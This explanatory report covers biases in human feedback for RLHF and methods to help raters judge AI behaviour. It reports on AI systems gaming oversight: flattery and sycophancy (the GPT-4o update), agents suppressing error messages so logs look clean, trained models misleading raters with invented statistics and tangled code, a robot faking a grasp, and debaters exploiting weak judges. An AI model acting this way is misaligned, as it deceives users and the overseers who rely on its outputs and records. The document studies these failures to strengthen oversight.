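Suppose raters compare replies that are equally good but differ in length, and they pick the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of

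$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of the longer reply. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. If training reached its ideal end point, the odds of the policy writing the longer version instead of the shorter one would grow by a factor of

$$e^{\,0.41/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting policy. With β at 1, the factor is 1.5. A policy that used to write the two versions equally often now writes the longer one 60% of the time, which matches the raters' lean. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the policy writes the longer version 98% of the time.

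Much smaller biases can matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% produces a score gap of about 0.12. With β at 0.1, that gap moves the policy from 50% to 77%.

Real training usually stops short of the ideal, and other qualities of a reply also affect its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition for replies that endorse the user's belief. At the start of training, such replies become more common if their average reward is higher than that of the other replies. The initial push is proportional to

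$$p(1-p) \times (\text{average reward with the feature} - \text{average reward without it})$$

where p is the share of replies that already have the feature. The push is therefore strongest when about half of the replies have it, and zero when none do, because training can't reward something the model never writes. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

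### Length, formatting and tone

Hosking and colleagues also had people score replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Scores rose with length until the replies became repetitive, and they correlated strongly with how assertive the replies seemed (0.68). These are only correlations, and better replies may be longer and more assertive for good reason. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest preference for longer replies in its data, with length, sentiment and politeness each having limited influence on their own.

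Both projects tested features the researchers already suspected of influencing ratings. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in seven preference datasets. This small neural network describes the difference between two replies as a combination of a few features from a learned set of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression then estimated how much the feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

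| Where the comparisons came from | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' replies | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
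| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |

Raters consistently preferred structured formatting, but the effect of tone depended on the setting. PRISM's participants discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where a firm opinion from a chatbot is less welcome than in answer to a practical question. The effect of politeness also varies. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), the ratings in MultiPref and PRISM favour politer replies, but general votes from a chatbot arena don't appear to.

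If a developer asks which reply people prefer, a rater's liking for bullet points is part of the answer. It is a bias if it affects the answer to a different question, such as whether a reply gives financial advice. Nearly all the published figures concern preferences, so they don't measure how much formatting or length affects judgments about whether a reply follows a rule. Hosking's question about factual errors is the closest to such a judgment, because it has a right answer.

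The figure for refusals matters most for the financial rule, because following that rule sometimes requires a chatbot to decline. Most of the Arena refusals that Movva and colleagues examined were correct responses to toxic requests, yet voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe alternative. A developer who trained on such votes would teach the policy to prefer almost any other response to a refusal.

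### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in the human comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and closeness to the user's beliefs. They fitted a regression to predict the human choices from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

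No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a persuasive but wrong answer to a correction.

Optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds. But during reinforcement learning, the language model increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference comparisons can't be its only source.

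Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, however, and Sharma's regression did not separate this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

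Across all claims, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of the pairs from Anthropic's data, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 10.6 points, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. The researchers call this preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That is a fair description of the data, but excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. That is nearly the 60% in the length example, a preference that training could turn into something close to a fixed habit.

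The gap is most informative when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about moral and personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred pushback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the raters' roles explain part of the difference, since Arena visitors vote for the reply they like, while Community Alignment asks people to think about values. But the replies differed too, since Arena usually pairs two different models, while all the Community Alignment replies to a prompt come from one. No one has yet had both groups judge the same replies, which would separate the two explanations.

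### Position on the screen

The cleanest test for order bias is to show raters the same two replies in both orders. Jha did this with AI raters, which often changed which reply they preferred when the order was swapped. The evidence on people is weaker. Wang and colleagues' human raters leaned slightly towards the second reply, but they saw each pair in only one order.

Order bias is the easiest of these biases to make harmless. If the software randomizes the order of the replies, a preference for the second one is equally likely to help either reply, so it acts as random error. The bias becomes dangerous when position correlates with something else. For example, if the software always shows the newer model's reply second, the bias will look like an improvement in the model.

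### The raters' own outlook

Raters' culture and politics also affect their ratings. A rater who sees buying a home as a normal part of adulthood may not notice that "stop renting as soon as you can" is a financial recommendation. If most of the raters share that view, the reward model will learn that the rule allows such advice.

Researchers can't randomly assign people a political outlook, so the evidence comes from comparing existing groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research in which raters' beliefs and identities influenced what they labelled as toxic. They also cite a finding that language datasets align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Large collections of ratings now record who the raters are. The HUMAINE leaderboard, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses, holds 174,000 votes comparing chatbots, along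 with each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. Such data can show that groups prefer different replies, but not whether the difference is due to politics or to something correlated with it, such as age or the subjects people ask about.

Ratings can also look politically biased when they aren't. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on the data could still learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including in replies to people who want to know about it.

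### Testing for a suspected bias

In a matched-pair test, the developer makes two versions of a reply that differ only in the suspected feature and deserve the same verdict. Different raters judge each version, because someone who sees both may guess what is being tested.

| Suspected lean | Matched versions for the financial rule | Sign of a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An explanation of index funds in 50 words, and the same explanation with a worked example | Raters flag one version more often |
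| Tone | "Put it into gold" and "You might perhaps put it into gold" | The hedged tip passes more often |
| Agreement | The tip "Yes, buy gold", given to a user who is keen on gold and to one who has doubts | The tip passes more often when the user wanted it |
| Outlook | The same reply, judged by raters from different countries | Flagging rates differ between countries |

It is hard to change only one feature of a reply. Hosking's instruction to sound uncertain raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious replies tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers dealt with these side effects by excluding refusals and checking the facts themselves. When the rating is a verdict on a rule, having a person edit a sentence or two is safer than having a model rewrite the whole reply.

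Smaller biases take more judgments to detect. With about 200 independent judgments, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting that raters pick the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. If raters pick the longer reply only 53% of the time, the developer needs about 2,200 judgments for the same chance of detecting it. Few developers will run a test that large for every feature, though a bias that small may still matter after training.

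Regression makes use of ratings the developer already has. For each pair, someone records how the replies differ, and the model estimates a weight for each difference:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = w_1 \times \text{difference in length} + w_2 \times \text{difference in formatting} + \dots$$

This method can screen dozens of features at once, but a weight shows only that a feature correlates with winning. If longer replies contain more useful information and nobody measured usefulness, the weight on length will include the effect of usefulness. Rule verdicts are harder to check for bias because some features should predict them. For example, replies that name a particular company are more likely to break the financial rule. The developer should therefore use replies whose correct verdicts are known and look for features that predict the raters' mistakes.

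A regression also can't find a bias that raters had no chance to show. If every reply in a dataset is confident, the ratings can't show how raters would treat a cautious one. Movva and colleagues found, for instance, that PRISM's replies differed in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in topic and values. Their features recovered only about two thirds of what a trained reward model had learned about the raters' choices. The remaining third could include other biases.

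### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, this behaviour had led the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it started restoring the previous version.

The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that one of them was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem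 to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of these results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

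The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

Thumbs-up clicks are also more prone to this bias than paid raters' judgments. Paid raters are assigned replies, get written instructions, and usually have no stake in the conversation. Users choose whether to click, have no instructions, and may be rating an opinion about their own business plan or marriage. Someone who wanted a share tip and got one has good reason to click thumbs-up, and the screen doesn't show any rule against financial advice. Clicks are good evidence of whether people were pleased, and a thumbs-down often reveals a real fault, but clicks aren't judgments about a norm.

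Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when quantitative results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Whether stress shifts raters' judgments

The biases above come from features of the reply or lasting traits of the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (July 2026, revised September 2026) suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, may also change how raters judge. Strained raters might come to favour replies that comfort the user immediately, validate them unconditionally, and delay suggesting outside help.

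If 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. Shared working conditions would also make the raters' judgments more alike. With raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't enlarge it.

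The proposed audit examines finished models because outsiders rarely have access to raters' records. The auditor collects 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: grief and trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline cases between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early validation appears, how often it comes without an "if" or "but", and the ratio of validation to practical suggestions. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be strongest on the distressing prompts and close to normal on the neutral ones, whereas ordinary training for a friendly tone should raise warmth on all prompts.

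The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan, with no results. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and its figures for the size of the effect are illustrative. The audit couldn't establish the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. A company that deliberately trained its chatbot to be gentler with grieving people would produce much the same pattern. It also isn't clear that strain would push judgments towards comfort, since it might just as well make raters hurried or impatient.

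A developer with access to its own raters can test the idea more directly. It could randomly assign raters to a batch of distressing conversations or a batch of neutral ones, then have everyone judge the same ordinary replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments of this sort, with ethical review because of the risk to the raters. A simpler first step is to use existing timestamps to check whether verdicts drift over a shift, and whether they drift further after upsetting material. For the financial rule, tired raters are more likely to skim and miss a recommendation.

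### What each remedy corrects

Warning raters about the bias is the simplest remedy, but it may not be enough. Instructions do influence what raters notice. When Hosking's workers had to check a reply for a list of errors before scoring it, their scores tracked those errors more closely. But they still marked replies shown with the wrong prompt as less factual, even though the facts hadn't changed and the instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately. A warning also works only if raters can recognise the bias in themselves, and raters misled by a confident tone don't realise it.

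Instructions can create a bias as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI rater whose grading criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the criteria played down those values. The researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble, so typical instructions may not have this effect.

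Balancing the dataset helps when the bias comes from the replies in it. If nearly all the replies that break the financial rule are long, a reward model may learn to penalise length. Adding short replies that break the rule and long ones that follow it will correct this. If the raters themselves favour long replies, balancing won't help, because they will favour them in a balanced dataset too.

In that case, someone has to change the labels or how training uses them. Movva and colleagues found the Arena pairs in which voters had most clearly rejected a refusal in favour of unsafe content, and reversed up to 1,000 of those votes. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the right answer on 46.2% of the safety questions in a standard test, up from 8.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. The model's other scores stayed about the same. The researchers did not test a chatbot trained with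 this reward model.

A length control keeps the votes but splits the score into one term for length and another for everything else. The developer fits both terms, then drops the length term when training the policy. In the example at the start, the 0.41 would go into the length term and be dropped with it. This method can overcorrect, since some replies are longer because they explain more, and the length term absorbs part of that merit too. Estimating the length term from matched pairs that differ only in padding reduces this risk.

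Developers can also penalise an unwanted feature directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, though it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. A penalty on all agreement would also apply when the user is right, so the developer needs some way to tell whether the user's claim is true.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On its offline test, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results suggest that a direct penalty can reduce a bias the developer has identified. But they depend on how OpenAI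 scores sycophancy, and a policy trained against a score may learn forms of flattery that the score doesn't detect.

Each of these remedies addresses only a feature that someone has already identified. A length control would not have reduced GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and penalizing flattery doesn't correct for raters who overlook hedged share tips. The testers who came closest to spotting the GPT-4o problem before release had used the model at length and couldn't quite say what was wrong. To find such problems, a developer can have people who know the norm well read samples of the policy's replies throughout training, then use matched pairs to test any oddity they notice more than once.

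## Helping raters judge behaviour that is hard to check

Even a careful rater can't find a fault that doesn't show in the material. Suppose a chatbot that can send email tells a user "I've sent you a summary of your options", and the email recommends a particular fund. A rater who sees only the conversation can't tell that the chatbot broke the financial rule. Raters can also miss a fault that does show. The recommendation might appear within three pages about convertible bonds, when the rater has two minutes and no training in finance. Or the chatbot might recommend the fund openly and add that this is "simply what the arithmetic implies", and the rater might read every word and believe it.

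Raters who can't see what happened need a better record of it, and those who lack the knowledge or time to check it need help checking. Raters whom the chatbot has wrongly persuaded need information it doesn't control, because more explanation from the chatbot may only make them more confident in their mistake.

### When raters see only part of what happened

A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let raters estimate depth. Hiring more raters wouldn't have helped, since they would all have watched from the same misleading angle.

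Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF learns in such situations. Their imaginary rater sees some observations o, forms a belief about the events s that could lie behind them, and judges by the expected value under that belief. Training therefore recovers an apparent value instead of the true value G:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

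Here B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to events s after seeing o.

In the paper's main example, an agent can try to install software, and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 (because the user doesn't find out), and not trying 0.

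| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value if the rater thinks 10% of silent logs hide an error | Apparent value if the rater thinks 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| Tries and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1.5 | 4.65 | 2.2 |

Training with the trusting rater teaches the agent to hide its errors, although this is worse for the user. The agent learns to show them when the rater is more suspicious, with the change occurring when the rater suspects about 71% of silent logs.

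Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation". The trained policy looks better to raters than the truly best policy does, and they overestimate it by more. But suspicious raters can cause problems too. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on long, detailed logging, which the rater dislikes. A rater who assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation will teach it to turn on the logging anyway. This is "overjustification", in which raters underestimate the agent less, but it behaves worse by their own standards. A chatbot that attaches a page of disclaimers to every answer about savings might be doing the same thing.

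They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and RLHF ranks a worse policy above the best one, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Their experiments used a simulated rater and very small problems, and they assume that raters don't learn how the agent tends to behave. Real raters might become more suspicious after catching the agent misleading them once.

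A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for some of this. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy, Lang and colleagues found it in three by accounting for the rater's beliefs, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can't recover information the rater never received. For example, if a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, no number of ratings can establish that suppressing them is bad.

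No one knows raters' beliefs that precisely, either. A theoretical follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), accepts that exact models of these beliefs are unrealistic and looks for looser ones that would still work. Beliefs can also shift with what raters hear beforehand. In an experiment for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers changed people's preferences by priming their beliefs about what the agent could do. Someone who thinks an agent is highly skilled may approve the start of a risky plan that the agent can't complete.

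Giving raters better records is a more practical remedy. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings of partial records with a few expensive ratings of full ones. In the email example, a developer could show some raters the sent messages and check how often that changes the verdict.

### When training makes mistakes more convincing

Raters can accept a wrong answer even when they have all the information they need to judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

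For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, each against a different reward model. One reward model was task-specific and trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, while the other was general and trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the participants, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

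Thirty-five freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. All the raters had passed a trial round. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They judged outputs from both versions of the model on 250 questions from each task.

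| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

Raters approved of the trained models' answers more often, but those answers were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They put in no less effort after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes on reading-task answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

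The participants' explanations show that the trained models misled them by inventing statistics, picking out misleading quotations and arguing consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier versions had sometimes contradicted themselves. The trained models also wrote tangled programs that people could test but not easily read. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

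The main qualification is in the paper's appendix. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct, accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. They tested this on 160 of the 250 questions. The result suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the rewards were worse than ordinary ones. They found that the code for the reading task cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but had no way to check them against the text. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll retrained the model, it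 chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full stories, and added written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the missing-story problems back, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. In the programming task, they found that the code had truncated about a third of the prompts, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

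The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They defended the cuts as common in popular training software, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters lack time to check long articles. This is true of many raters, but Wen's participants had the passage, and Wen's paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

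The human results still matter because they show that capable people do badly at judging a model that has learned to sound right. They are much weaker evidence that a well-built training run will produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The reward model that was not given the story, like the raters watching the robot hand, lacked relevant facts, and the remedy in both cases is to supply them.

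### Showing the evidence

The chatbot Sparrow could search the web, and raters saw its reply alongside the passages it had found. Glaese and colleagues reported that the evidence supported the reply to a factual question 78% of the time. This figure does not measure how much the passages improved raters' verdicts. A passage can also support a false statement if the website is wrong or the chatbot has chosen the passage selectively.

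Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, directly measured how AI assistance affects raters. They took 1,918 sentences from real Gemini replies, each with a trusted label for accuracy, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The assistance experiment focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so raters who always followed it would often have been wrong.

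Ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output or none of it. Raters who saw none were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help.

When the fact-checker was right, its quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the quotations did not reduce accuracy (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when it was right, to between 84% and 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters had seen warnings in several places on the screen that the fact-checker could be mistaken.

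The benefit didn't last into a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now lowered accuracy.

Checking a fact is also different from applying a rule. A rater can't search the web to find out whether "most people your age do best with a cheap index fund" is a recommendation. The relevant evidence for the financial rule is in the conversation, such as an earlier message in which the user mentioned an inheritance. An assistant could display that message next to the reply and let the rater decide.

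### Splitting the task into parts

A long reply is easier for a rater to judge one claim at a time. Jain's fact-checker divided each sentence into separate claims, but the display that helped most left out the list of claims, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting was useful. Jain and colleagues cite a review that found people and AI are more likely to do well together when the AI does part of a task instead of all of it.

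The developer can split the verdict on a rule into smaller questions. For the financial rule, a rater might judge whether the reply mentions a financial choice, whether it favours one option, and whether it directs that option at the user. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, used this kind of checklist. Graduate students marked each item as pass or fail, and pairs of them agreed on 89% to 99% of verdicts about whether the agent had fully completed its task (kappa 0.77 to 0.88). The study had no comparison group without a checklist, so some of that agreement may have arisen because the question was easy.

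When a judgement is split into parts that must all be right, small mistakes add up. A rater who answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all ten right only 60% of the time. Splitting can also hide a violation that no single part contains. An assistant might tell a user in one message that younger savers can take more risk, in the next that bonds are the low-risk choice, and in a third how to open an account for buying shares. Three raters with one message each could reasonably pass all of them, though together they amount to investment advice, so someone still has to read the whole conversation.

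### AI-written critiques

A critique is a second model's account of what is wrong with a reply. A good critique saves the rater from searching for the problem. For example, if the second model quotes a sentence about index funds and objects that it recommends a product, the rater only has to decide whether the objection is correct.

Jain and colleagues summarise the 2024 results for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A critic model that reports more real faults also tends to invent more, and these invented faults can mislead raters. The fact-checker's written reasoning, which was much like a critique, helped raters when it was right but misled them when it was wrong.

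A critic can also determine which records people never see. For *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed errors that AI judges had flagged in records of agents' work, and the dataset contains only records in which at least one judge had flagged something. This filter suits a study of AI judges, but a developer who used it for safety checks would never show raters a violation that all the judges had missed. Also sending raters a random sample of unflagged records would give some idea of how many violations the judges miss.

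To reduce over-trust, the developer can have raters record a verdict before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide first reduced their reliance on AI advice. This takes more time, but it also lets the developer check whether the critic is doing harm, by measuring how often raters change from a correct verdict to a wrong one after reading the critique.

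### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and the rater decides which answer is right. The hope, first set out in 2018, is that a debater can expose the flaw in a false argument more easily than the rater could find it alone.

Early results on debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) recounts that short debates did not help people in 2022, but that in a 2023 experiment debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In later work without a hidden text, judges who read debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly.

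Carro and colleagues ran their own study with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, with ten pairs on each of ten unfamiliar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

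The 16-point gain is weak evidence of a large benefit. Random guessing gives 50%, and the reported percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group, so their final score isn't clearly better than chance. They also started about ten points below the single-adviser group, which left more room to improve. Results from larger groupings support a real but modest benefit. Accuracy was 61.3% when the researchers pooled these people with others who had read a debate before a group discussion. The discussions themselves didn't improve accuracy, but combining individual verdicts by vote, with more weight for confident people, raised it to 65.3%.

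In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, one group of raters saw two opposing arguments about each sentence. This debate avoided the over-trust that a single argument had caused, but it also didn't help when the fact-checker was right, and raters did significantly worse than with quotations alone. The debate was only a single exchange, and raters may have ignored it.

Some developers may use debate to train models as well as to help raters. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training with debate produces less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Another 2026 study they describe found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them.

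Debate seems most promising for a norm when one side can point to evidence that raters can check, such as a line in a log or a sentence in an email. It is less likely to settle whether the calculation about credit-card debt counts as advice, because both debaters can make a reasonable case. The developer should decide that point in the instructions rather than leave it to whoever argues better.

### Agents that act over many steps

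All these problems get worse when an agent acts as well as writes. Suppose a user gives an agent access to a savings account and asks it to "tidy things up". At step 23 of 60, the agent selects a fund from a menu. Its final summary reads "Your accounts are now in order", and the task looks complete. The agent never told the user what to buy, but it chose for them, and the rule should specify whether it covers such choices.

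| Record | What a rater can check | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | Mistakes it missed or didn't mention |
| Actions: clicks, commands, messages | Each choice, in order | Whether an action worked |
| Effects: changed files, accounts, sent emails | What is different afterwards | How it came about, and anything the agent undid |
| Logs from the outside systems | Errors and events independent of the agent's account | The reasons for an action |

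A rater needs the actions and the effects at least, and should read the agent's summary last, if at all. Logs are only independent if the agent can't edit or suppress them, as it could in the software example. (Norms about an agent's motives raise a further difficulty, since none of these records shows a motive directly.)

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested whether ten volunteers could tell, from text alone, if an AI had followed instructions about how to work, had only appeared to, or had partly complied. Agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.13), and the majority recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was deliberately hard and used only 29 pairs of sessions, so the result shows that raters can fail this badly, but not that they usually do.

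Full records, by contrast, contain mostly irrelevant material. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of agents using the web. The agents took about 12 steps each, but only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The researchers built a tool that picks out the relevant pages, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the evidence. Users can explore these pages to check further.

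They tested it on 14 people with eight tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in four of the tasks. Participants had up to five minutes to accept the answer or correct it. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82.1% with the tool and 75.0% without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 attempts (67.9%) with the tool and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without.

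These figures may understate how often people noticed a fault, since someone who knew the agent was wrong could still fail to find the right answer. But even when four of the eight answers were faulty, a far higher rate than most raters would encounter, people failed to correct the faulty answer about a third of the time. The tool also missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so its selection is not a complete record for anyone looking for violations.

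Reviews take much longer on harder material. Reviewers checking flagged errors for *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes per record of a customer-service agent and 30 minutes per record of a coding agent. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, the company supplying the reviewers reported 1.7 hours for the first review, 15 minutes to classify mistakes and 1.2 hours for a second review. The recordings show people, not agents, doing the tasks and average only about 12 minutes. At $20 an hour, those 3.15 hours cost $63, over ninety times the 67 cents for a two-minute verdict on a chatbot's reply.

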